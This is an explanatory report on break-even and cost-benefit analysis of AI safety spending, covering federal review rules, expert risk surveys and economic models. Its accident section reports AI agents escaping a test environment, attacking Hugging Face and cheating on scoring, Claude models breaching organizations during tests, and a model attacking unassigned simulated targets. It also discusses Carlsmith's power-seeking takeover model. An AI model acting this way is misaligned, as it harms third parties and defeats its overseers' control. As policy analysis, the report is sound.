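Large attacks may not be the main source of losses. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects AI accidents to become a normal part of business as companies connect unpredictable software to already complicated systems. He borrows the idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable when the parts of a system interact in ways nobody can foresee and there is no slack to fix an error. Jackson and his RAND colleague David Frelinger had earlier drawn up plausible AI incidents by analogy with cyberattacks, industrial accidents and natural disasters.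 These incidents would cost from millions of dollars to billions or more, and all fell well short of a national catastrophe.

Preventing many modest accidents can justify as much spending as preventing one huge one. A program costing $10 billion a year would break even by preventing 100 accidents a year that cost $100 million each, or one a year as costly as NotPetya. The frequent accidents would be much easier to analyze, because after a few years there would be a record to count, as there is for road crashes. Mueller and Stewart's method was designed for frequent harms like these.

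Frequent accidents also change which measures look good. Jackson argues for resilience, which means limiting the damage and recovering quickly whatever the cause. In the benefit formula, resilience lowers the losses from an accident, not its probability. Jackson says it could even be a competitive advantage. Suppose one country gains $300 billion a year from AI and loses a fifth of that to accidents, while a more cautious country gains $270 billion and loses a twentieth. The cautious country comes out ahead, with about $257 billion against $240 billion. The figures are invented, and Jackson offers scenarios rather than measurements, but he is right that the benefits of AI should be counted after subtracting accident losses.

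### Extinction, and the share of risk removed

The table's last column is harder to use. Analysts could compare 150 Boston-size attacks a year with the plots that police had uncovered, but nobody can observe whether the yearly chance of extinction has fallen by 1 in 45,000. Judging whether a measure could achieve such a cut requires estimating both the baseline risk and the share of it that the measure removes.

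The next table does this for $75 billion a year. Each entry is how often the disaster would have to happen without the measure.

| Share of risk removed | $10 billion cyberattack | $1 trillion catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 15 a year | 1 every 7 years | 1 in 23,000 a year |
| 10 percent | 75 a year | 3 every 4 years | 1 in 4,500 a year |
| 1 percent | 750 a year | 7.5 a year | 1 in 450 a year |
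| 0.1 percent | 7,500 a year | 75 a year | 1 in 45 a year |

In the first two columns, a measure that removes little of the risk doesn't pay for itself, however great one thinks the danger is. Nobody thinks the country faces 75 catastrophes a year costing a trillion dollars each, since together they would cost more than twice what the economy produces. Even if a measure removes 50 percent of the risk, the break-even rate is high. So, as with terrorism, the conclusion doesn't depend much on the guess about effectiveness.

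Extinction is different because some serious person might defend each yearly risk in its column. A yearly risk of 1 in 45 is about 20 percent over a decade, 1 in 450 is about 2 percent, and 1 in 4,500 is about 0.2 percent. Which of these is plausible depends on the evidence about AI itself. But even two people who agree on a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 can still disagree about whether the program pays for itself. It does so only if it removes more than 2.2 percent of the risk, and nobody can tell whether it would remove 1 percent or 5 percent.

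A cheaper program can be less effective and still pay for itself, but the same problem remains. With the same 1 in 1,000 baseline, a $10 billion program has to remove about 0.3 percent of the risk, and a $1 billion program about 0.03 percent. Someone who thinks the baseline is 1 in a million a year would reject all of them, because even the $1 billion program would have to remove 29 percent of the risk.

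A safety measure can raise risk as well as lower it, so a cheaper program may fail the test even if it needs to cut the risk by only 0.03 percent. Research on controlling AI may help companies build more powerful systems sooner, and a rule in one country may push work to a less careful country. Suppose a program has a 60 percent chance of cutting the risk by 1 percent and a 40 percent chance of raising it by 1 percent. The average cut is 0.2 percent, so to break even the program needs a baseline risk five times as high as if the 1 percent cut were certain. If the two chances were equal, the average cut would be zero and the program would not break even at any baseline.

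The required cut in risk also depends on how long the effect lasts. An airport guard reduces risk only while someone pays the guard, but a research finding may stay useful for years. If $10 billion spent once produced methods that worked for a decade, the required cut in each of those years would be about 1 in 3.4 million, the same as for a program costing $1 billion a year. But AI changes quickly, and a technique that works on this year's systems may not work on those of 2030.

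A large program can also fail a cost-benefit test even though part of it is well worth funding. Suppose the baseline risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, so removing 1 percent of it is worth $3.4 billion. If the first $1 billion removes 1 percent of the risk and the next $9 billion removes only another 1 percent, the first part returns more than three times its cost and the rest returns less than half of its cost. The whole program fails because it costs $10 billion and returns $6.8 billion, which is a reason to test additions to a budget separately.

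Most AI safety measures would also reduce more than one kind of harm, and the analyst can add the benefits. Suppose a program costs $10 billion a year. It prevents one $10 billion cyberattack every two years, which is worth $5 billion a year, and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 500, which is worth another $2 billion. Cutting the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 1.1 million would cover the remaining $3 billion. The case for a program that reduces several risks therefore depends much less on the most speculative one.

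### A year's delay

Delay has a much higher threshold. On the earlier assumption that new AI systems would add a percentage point to growth for ten years and save some lives, a one-year delay costs about $3.3 trillion. To break even, it would have to lower the chance that AI ever kills everyone in the country by about 1 in 1,000. If new systems added a tenth as much growth and saved no lives, the required reduction would be about 1 in 11,000.

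To be worthwhile, a year of delay would have to remove a fiftieth of the total risk for someone who puts that risk at 5 percent, and all of it for someone who puts it at 0.1 percent. Bostrom's model requires a cut about six times as large, from 20 percent to 19.4 percent at the actual death rate. He assumes that superintelligence would give people more than a thousand extra years of life, so they lose far more by waiting.

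Delaying a disaster by a year has value even if the risk stays the same, because everyone who would have died gets one more year of life. If a life is valued at $10 million and that value is spread over 40 remaining years, each year is worth $250,000 per person, or $85 trillion for the whole population. If the total risk is above about 4 percent, a one-year delay is therefore worth more than $3.3 trillion. At a risk of 0.1 percent, it is worth only $85 billion.

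### RAND's study of a $10 billion program

*Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (RAND, 2026) is a break-even study of a proposed $10 billion US research program. According to a summary on Society Speaks (2026), a website where people vote on policy claims, the researchers asked whether the investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

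Varying the assumptions makes sense here because it shows how much the answer depends on the share of risk removed. Based on the figures in the tables above, which are separate from RAND's, spending $10 billion once would pay for itself if it ever prevented one attack the size of NotPetya, if it lowered the total chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point, or if it lowered the total chance of extinction by 1 in 340,000.

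Counting AI's benefits departs from the terrorism calculation, because guards and body scanners produce little besides security, while more trustworthy AI would be worth something even if no disaster were coming. The New Lines Institute argues that today's most versatile machine learning is too unreliable for the most sensitive uses. If new AI would add $300 billion to the economy in its first year, a $10 billion program would pay for itself that year by raising the gain a little over 3 percent.

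That argument can easily overcount the benefits, because companies would do some of this work anyway to sell their products to hospitals and banks. The case for public money is stronger when the dangers fall on people who aren't the companies' customers.

The $10 billion program would be large for government research. It equals about three years of federal spending on AI research outside defense, which was about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*. In 2021 a national commission had recommended raising that annual spending to $16 billion by fiscal 2025. There may not be enough good researchers and projects to absorb an extra $10 billion, in which case the last few billion will reduce risk much less than the first.

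The interests behind the break-even study deserve the same scrutiny as those behind Mueller and Stewart's work. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI is funded by operating income and philanthropic gifts. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) lists Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), Longview and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in AI companies and a major donor to AI safety, among the supporters of RAND's work on the geopolitics of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy and Longview were also the two largest funders of AI safety work in 2025. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings, and there is no evidence that these donors paid for the break-even study. Still, a reader who gives Mueller's work slightly less weight because of his long campaign against exaggerated threats should probably do the same with this study.

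### Break-even analysis in federal rules

Congress can fund a research program without a cost-benefit test, but a federal regulation usually needs one. When a rule would affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year, the agency writing it must estimate its costs and benefits and send the analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office.

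Circular A-4, the budget office's guide to regulatory analysis, tells agencies to use break-even analysis (also called threshold analysis) when they can't quantify important benefits. The Department of Homeland Security has used this method for several travel security rules because it couldn't estimate how often attacks would happen.

The Biden administration issued a new version of the circular in November 2023, and several of its changes would have raised the estimated benefits of preventing a very large disaster. It gave agencies more room to account for people's aversion to risk, so a measure against a huge loss could be worth more than the average loss it prevents. Agencies could also more easily count effects on people abroad. The new version lowered the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts mark down future benefits, from the older 3 and 7 percent to 2 percent, and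 to even lower rates for the distant future.

The discount rate matters when the danger is far away. Suppose the government spends $75 billion today to prevent an extinction that might happen in 20 years. At a 7 percent discount rate, the program has to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 12,000 to pay for itself. At 2 percent, it has to lower it by about 1 in 30,000. This 2.5-fold difference would decide whether many ordinary regulations pass a cost-benefit test, but it is small next to the hundredfold uncertainty about how well the measure works.

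In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to withdraw the 2023 version of Circular A-4, its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, and reinstate the 2003 version. The 2003 version also allows break-even analysis, and it lets agencies add a calculation with a lower discount rate when a rule affects future generations. It tells agencies to focus on effects on people in the United States and report foreign effects separately. Even counting only people in the United States, the loss from extinction would be valued at $3.4 quadrillion. For rules that affect the economy by more than $1 billion a year, the 2003 version requires a formal analysis of uncertainty with probabilities, so an agency writing an AI rule that large could not easily stop at the break-even number.

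Whether such a test could block a rule on frontier AI depends mostly on what the rule does. If a reporting rule cost ten companies a total of $200 million a year, it would break even by preventing one $10 billion loss every 50 years. An agency could make that case in a page. A rule that delayed new systems by a year could cost trillions of dollars. Its defenders would have to argue that it reduces the risk of extinction, and the officials reviewing it would be expected to question their estimates.

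In practice, the review is weaker than it sounds. Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock surveyed the evidence in 2008 and concluded that economic analysis had had little effect on regulation. Agencies often write the analysis after they have settled the rule, and many analyses are short and contain few figures. Susan Dudley, who once ran OIRA, wrote in 2022 that agencies withdrew only about 6 percent of the rules under review and that the office returned fewer than 1 percent. The office has the most influence over narrow technical rules with good data, where an analyst can show that a slightly looser limit would save money. It might have that kind of influence over a rule that set a precise threshold for testing AI models, but probably not over a broad duty to manage risk.

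Opponents also challenge most major rules in court. Judges can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious", but they usually uphold it if the agency gives a reason for each choice in its analysis, even a disputed one. Sunstein, who also once ran OIRA, has speculated that a rule costing $600 million to prevent a financial crisis would hold up without any estimate of its benefits. An AI rule aimed at a disaster that has never happened would be in a similar position. In 2011, however, a federal appeals court threw out a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on electing company directors because the agency had not properly assessed the rule's economic effects.

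The bigger legal risk is probably that the agency lacks the power to write the rule. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. An agency that relied on an old statute to regulate frontier AI would have to persuade a judge that Congress meant to allow it, and a good cost-benefit analysis wouldn't help with that.

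The Trump order that brought back the 2003 circular also sets limits that may be a greater obstacle than the test. It directs agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to keep the total cost of their new rules, minus the savings from repeals, below zero. That total leaves out benefits, so a rule whose benefits far exceed its costs could still be held up until the agency found enough to repeal. The order exempts rules on national security and homeland security, and an administration that wanted a frontier AI rule could try to write it as one of those.

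## What evidence is there on how likely and how large AI harms are?

An AI safety program costing $10 billion a year breaks even if it prevents one cyberattack as costly as NotPetya each year, or if it lowers the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 340,000. To judge whether a program could do either, an analyst needs some idea of how likely each harm is without it. Mueller and Stewart could work from a list of terrorist plots. The evidence on AI consists of a short list of accidents, a few controlled tests, and many expert guesses about disasters that have never happened.

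### Accidents so far

The best-documented accident is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to SMARTmania's Czech news article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, mainly to work out how the test was scored and cheat on it.

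Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the break-ins happened during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what these incidents cost, and there are no reports of deaths. If each of the four victims lost $50 million in repairs, investigations and interrupted work, which is probably a high guess, the total would be $200 million. That is less than a third of the $660 million a year that charities and two government institutes spend on AI safety. This spending would fail the test even if it prevented four such break-ins every year, so the case for it depends on worse harms in the future.

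The true losses could be higher. The pauses that followed may have cost the developers more than the break-ins cost their victims, much as the disruption in Boston cost more than the deaths. Some incidents may also have gone undetected. The OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know about the break-in, according to a Bloomberg article published in Greek on Insider.gr.

Losses from ordinary cybercrime are much better documented. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, about double the 2022 figure, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts to forecast the figure for 2031. The median expert expected $46 billion if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly. The $24 billion difference is a rough estimate of the losses that faster AI progress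 would add that year. A $10 billion program aimed at cybercrime would have to prevent about two-fifths of those added losses to break even.

The institute also asked for the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62 percent, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) said 70 percent, and the public said 35 percent. The experts put about a quarter of their probability before 2031, which implies roughly a 15 percent chance by then, or about 3 percent a year.

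The panel's 3 percent forecast is hard to use because the question covers events of very different sizes. Fifty deaths at $10 million each come to $500 million, about the loss from the Boston bombing. The expected loss is then $15 million a year, slightly more than the budget of the US testing center. If the event does $100 billion of damage, about half the loss from 11 September, the expected loss is $3 billion a year.

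### What tests can show

A test can measure whether AI makes one step toward a disaster easier. The most careful study of this kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), is a randomized trial of whether chatbots help novices in a real laboratory. Chatbots do well on written tests of virology, and many people fear that they could help an amateur make a pathogen.

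The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these participants, 76 could use the internet but not AI, and the other 77 could also use the leading chatbots with the safety filters off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

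Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) finished the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that chance could easily explain. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent), and they did so about six days sooner. On the harder task of assembling DNA, the chatbots often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

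So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the researchers would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 (AI reduces success) to 2.6.

An analyst can put that multiplier into the benefit formula. In an invented example, amateurs without AI have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion outbreak, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If AI makes them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the expected loss rises by $400 million a year, or by $1.6 billion at the top of the multiplier's range. But the trial did not measure the baseline risk, which is 1 in 1,000 here. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and newer models may help more than those of 2025.

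The trial also allowed a rare check on expert forecasts. Before the results were known, biologists and superforecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish. They overestimated the AI group's success fivefold.

The hacking tests at Britain's AI Security Institute are more worrying. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes pre-release tests of an OpenAI model with its filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model, without being asked, attacked simulated targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they would install. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3 percent of runs.

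A rate per simulated run doesn't convert into attacks per year, because the number of real attacks would also depend on how many people get an unfiltered model and how well real targets defend themselves. But the Hugging Face incident makes the result harder to dismiss as an artifact of the test, since those agents also went after targets that nobody had assigned to them.

### Asking the experts

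Researchers can't estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction by counting past cases or running experiments, so the only figures come from asking experts or forecasters. The largest series comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the latest survey, whose answers date from December 2024.

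Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, describes the survey. The group wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. One question asked for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent, up from 5 percent and 16.2 percent in the 2023 survey.

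The usual objection is the low response rate. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), an online summary of the 2023 round, argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have bothered to open the survey. About half of the 1,489 people who answered an extinction question in 2024, or around 760 researchers, put the probability at 10 percent or more. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation would have given a lower figure, about 4 percent of those invited hold that view. The objection therefore weakens the median much more than it weakens the claim that many qualified people are worried. The sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

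Researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. They gave 2042 as the year when machines will have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked when machines could take over every occupation. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Researchers whose answers to such similar questions differ by 56 years are unlikely to have a precise view of the risk of extinction.

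Estimates depend even more on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that audience members at a public event at Harvard put the risk at about 50 percent on average before the talks began. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the odds of extinction to a coin toss in a series of interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published in 2026. Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts and says that they aren't representative. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers. Because the models were trained on human writing, including writing about these surveys, their agreement with people adds almost no evidence.

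The Forecasting Research Institute tried harder to get careful answers in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In four stages, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, exchanged arguments and revised their numbers, with prizes for accuracy and persuasion. A correct prediction of extinction could not be rewarded afterwards, so the institute paid participants for predicting each other's forecasts.

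In a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter said 0.25 percent or less. The organizers expected the two groups to converge as they pooled what they knew, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, but *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs".

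In a follow-up, the institute paired 11 skeptics with 11 people who were very concerned about AI to find out why they disagreed. Many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go well beyond AI, so more discussion seems less likely to produce a baseline probability.

To use these numbers in the formula, an analyst has to convert them into yearly risks:

| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Probability | Average yearly risk |
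|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38 percent | 1 in 20,000 |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3 percent | 1 in 2,600 |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2 percent | 1 in 3,700 |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 10 percent | 1 in 700 |
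| AI Impacts survey, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10 percent | 1 in 950, if spread over a century |
| Evan Hubinger, safety researcher at Anthropic, 2026 | Extinction within ten years | Over 10 percent | Over 1 in 95 |

The highest figure is more than 200 times the lowest, partly because the figures are for different outcomes. Averaging over the years is also crude, because most of these people expect the danger to be greatest when developers first build systems that surpass humans.

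### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the risk into steps, as Bunn and Mueller did for nuclear terrorism. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he considers a catastrophe in which AI systems seek power against the wishes of the people who built them. He gives a probability to each step by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones have happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act on its own at a very high level (65 percent).
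2. People have strong incentives to build it (80 percent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that stay within their designers' intentions than ones that don't but still look worth using (40 percent).
4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage (65 percent).
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent).
6. The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

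Multiplying the probabilities of all six steps gives about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. The first four steps give a 13.5 percent chance of AI doing more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070, a loss that is easier to compare with those Mueller and Stewart considered.

Splitting the estimate into steps lets readers see where they disagree, which a single guess would not. Someone who thinks that companies will solve the problem in step 3 before it matters can change 40 percent to 10 percent, and the total falls to 1.3 percent. The figures are still guesses, and the total is very sensitive to them. Six steps at 50 percent each give 1.6 percent, while six at 90 percent give 53 percent.

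### Are these numbers too unreliable to use?

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. The first is to count similar cases, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The third is judgment, and they call the resulting numbers guesses that look like measurements.

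A forecaster's good record doesn't show that their estimates of very small risks are accurate, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that this forecaster is the worse of the two, even though she might overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold.

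They also think most of the errors are overestimates. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules also encourage high estimates, because a forecaster who says zero and is wrong can receive an unlimited penalty. Someone unsure between a low and a high figure therefore does best to lean toward the high one.

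A proportionality test should use the average of the risks a forecaster considers possible, weighted by their likelihood, because expected loss depends on that average. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 10 percent, the average is about 5 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor describe such estimates as biased upward, but 5 percent is the right number to use, provided the forecaster has honest reasons for taking the 10 percent seriously.

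In a reply titled *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the host of the podcast Doom Debates called Narayanan and Kapoor's argument a basic misunderstanding of Bayesian probability, in which a probability can express how strongly someone believes something. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities to unique events. They object to governments using those probabilities to justify restricting what people do. In another reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, which has an interest in the answer, argues that forecasts are useful to policymakers alongside other tools such as scenario planning. Forecasts do make people accountable when events can prove them wrong, as the laboratory trial showed, but no one can check an extinction forecast in time for the result to be useful.

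A reader commenting on the essay made the better point that uncertainty about the risk also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's own position. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but it is hard to see how they know that if nobody can estimate the risk. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but they could also ask for policies that turn out well if the risk is high.

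The cost-benefit formula needs the probability of harm without the measure being evaluated, but AI companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. It is unclear whether a forecaster's 10 percent estimate assumes that this work will continue or that governments will step in. Asking for two forecasts partly solves this problem. Few surveys do this, but in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm in 24 areas, first on the current path and then with practical safety measures in place.

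Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government shouldn't take 10 percent from a survey and multiply it by the size of the harm. Their objection is weaker against a test that uses the whole range of estimates. They say that the superforecasters' estimates are the ones to trust, if any are. The superforecasters' median works out to a 1 in 20,000 chance of death each year for every person alive. Regulators have sometimes acted on smaller cancer risks from chemicals, so even the most skeptical group in the table puts the risk from AI well inside the range where regulators start to take notice.

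### Four errors, in both directions

Mueller and Stewart accused security officials of focusing on the worst case, adding probabilities when they should multiply them, ranking risks without measuring how large they are, and exaggerating the enemy's abilities. People who estimate AI risk can make the same errors or overcorrect for them.

The forecasting institute's panel thought a major AI accident was most likely to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 percent of researchers had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with the wrong goals. A government that prepared only for extinction would miss the harms these experts consider more likely, but one that ignored extinction would leave out far more expected deaths. A 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of losing all 340 million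 Americans amounts to 17,000 expected deaths a year, while a 3 percent yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 people amounts to 1.5.

A risk score that adds an AI model's biology exam result to the severity of a pandemic will be high even if no amateur can do the laboratory work. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, compares building a lethal virus to assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole structure. If the work takes ten steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all ten is about 1 in 1,000.

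That holds for one attempt by one route. A thousand independent attempts at 1 in 1,000 would give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and AI agents can make many attempts at once. There may also be several routes. The people Scripps interviewed imagine an AI tricking a scientist into making the virus, or running an automated laboratory itself. Carlsmith's 5 percent covers only AI that seeks power, and he says AI could cause a catastrophe in other ways. If misuse by terrorists added a separate 3 percent and war another 2 percent, the total would be nearly 10 percent.

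Rankings of AI risks can mislead even when they come with numbers. The 272 experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm, such as a million deaths or a $100 billion loss, within five years in 18 of the 24 areas. If the areas were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. The forecasting institute's experts gave only about 15 percent by 2031, for a much lower threshold that 50 deaths would meet. The areas surely overlap, and some, such as inequality, cause slow losses that a question about a single event would miss, but the 272 experts still seem to have been mostly expressing which risks bothered them. A low ranking can also make a risk seem less likely than experts think it is. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern, but someone who worries more about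 deepfakes can still think that extinction has a 10 percent chance.

News coverage can overstate estimates of AI risk. Hubinger wrote that he saw a greater than 10 percent chance of extinction within the next decade. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes this estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changes the period to "this decade", which ends in less than half that time. Headlines also tend to present the AI Impacts question as being about extinction alone, though it also covers people surviving but losing control. Interests can push estimates in both directions. An AI company may gain from seeming to build something powerful, but it may lose customers or face regulation if it seems dangerous. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her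 because a lab pays her.

### Do quiet years lower the risk?

Mueller and Stewart argued that if terrorists were as capable as officials claimed, there would have been much more terrorism after 2001. Skeptics can make the same argument about AI, since hundreds of millions of people have used chatbots since late 2022 without a catastrophe.

We can learn more from a quiet period about frequent harms than about rare ones. A threat of 300 Boston-size attacks a year would have become obvious within months, even with very good security. But if Hubinger is right that extinction has a 1 in 95 chance each year, the chance of four years without extinction is still 96 percent. If the superforecasters are right, it is almost 100 percent. After four such years, someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely should favor the superforecasters by only 51 to 49.

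AI is also changing much faster than terrorism. Terrorists had roughly the same weapons in 2010 as in 2000, so one decade was a fair guide to the next. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete reliably doubles about every four months. If the yearly risk of catastrophe was 0.1 percent in 2023 and doubles every year, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe through 2026 would be 98.5 percent, and the chance of one in the following four years would then be 22 percent. A safe record through 2026 would therefore be almost no evidence about the risk in later years.

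This reply also has a weakness. If people can answer every safe year by saying the next system will be the dangerous one, no evidence could ever lower the estimate. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim.

Smaller accidents can help estimate the risk of large ones. Clauset and Woodard could estimate the odds of a huge terrorist attack from thousands of smaller ones because the sizes followed a regular curve. AI has already had a handful of break-ins, but they have no loss figures and are far too few to fit a curve. How many more occur over the next few years will be informative. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026,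 *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

The forecasting institute's experts gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, with about half of that chance falling by 2035. If 2035 passes without such an event, anyone who held that forecast should lower the chance of one by 2050 to about 45 percent. If one happens before 2030, they should raise their estimates, and analysts would have their first large AI loss to measure.

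## What do economists find when they calculate how much to spend on AI safety?

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 about eight times as high as the median superforecaster did. A government that has to set a budget can't wait for the two groups to agree. Break-even analysis would help it judge a program of a given size but not choose the size. A few economists and philosophers have tried to calculate the right amount directly, and their answers range from nothing to most of what people consume.

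### Jones's model

In a 2024 paper, Charles Jones asked how long a society should run a dangerous AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks what share of income people should give up to lower the chance that it kills them.

Jones starts from Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response, mostly by staying home. Many experts think AI will be at least that dangerous over the next decade, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. Jones admits that the comparison is loose. The pandemic was short, and there is little reason to think that 4 percent was the right amount.

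The value of a statistical life gives him a firmer starting point. The $100,000 that it puts on avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is more than the $85,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year. The model then works in four steps:

1. A typical person divides their income between consumption and AI safety.
2. At the end of a period of about ten years, there is a single chance that AI kills everyone. The more people have spent on safety, the smaller the chance.
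3. Survivors enjoy the rest of their lives, which have a known value in money.
4. People should raise safety spending until the last dollar costs them as much enjoyment now as it adds in expected life later.

Rearranging the condition in the fourth step gives a short formula, where *s* is the share of income that goes to safety:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones considers 0.01 a plausible minimum, so 1 percent more money would cut the risk by at least a hundredth of a percent. He sets the risk at 1 percent over the next two decades. For the value of life, he divides $10 million by the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year, which gives about 180 years of consumption:

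0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

In an economy of $30 trillion, 1.8 percent is about $540 billion. The answer is the product of three numbers, so halving any one of them halves it. Jones offers no evidence for the 0.01.

Spending becomes less effective as it grows, so the full model replaces fixed effectiveness with a curve. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, leaving a risk of 0.75 percent. A second year's GDP would remove half of what was still removable, and so on. Jones assumes people have ten years to spend before the danger arrives and gives no weight to future generations.

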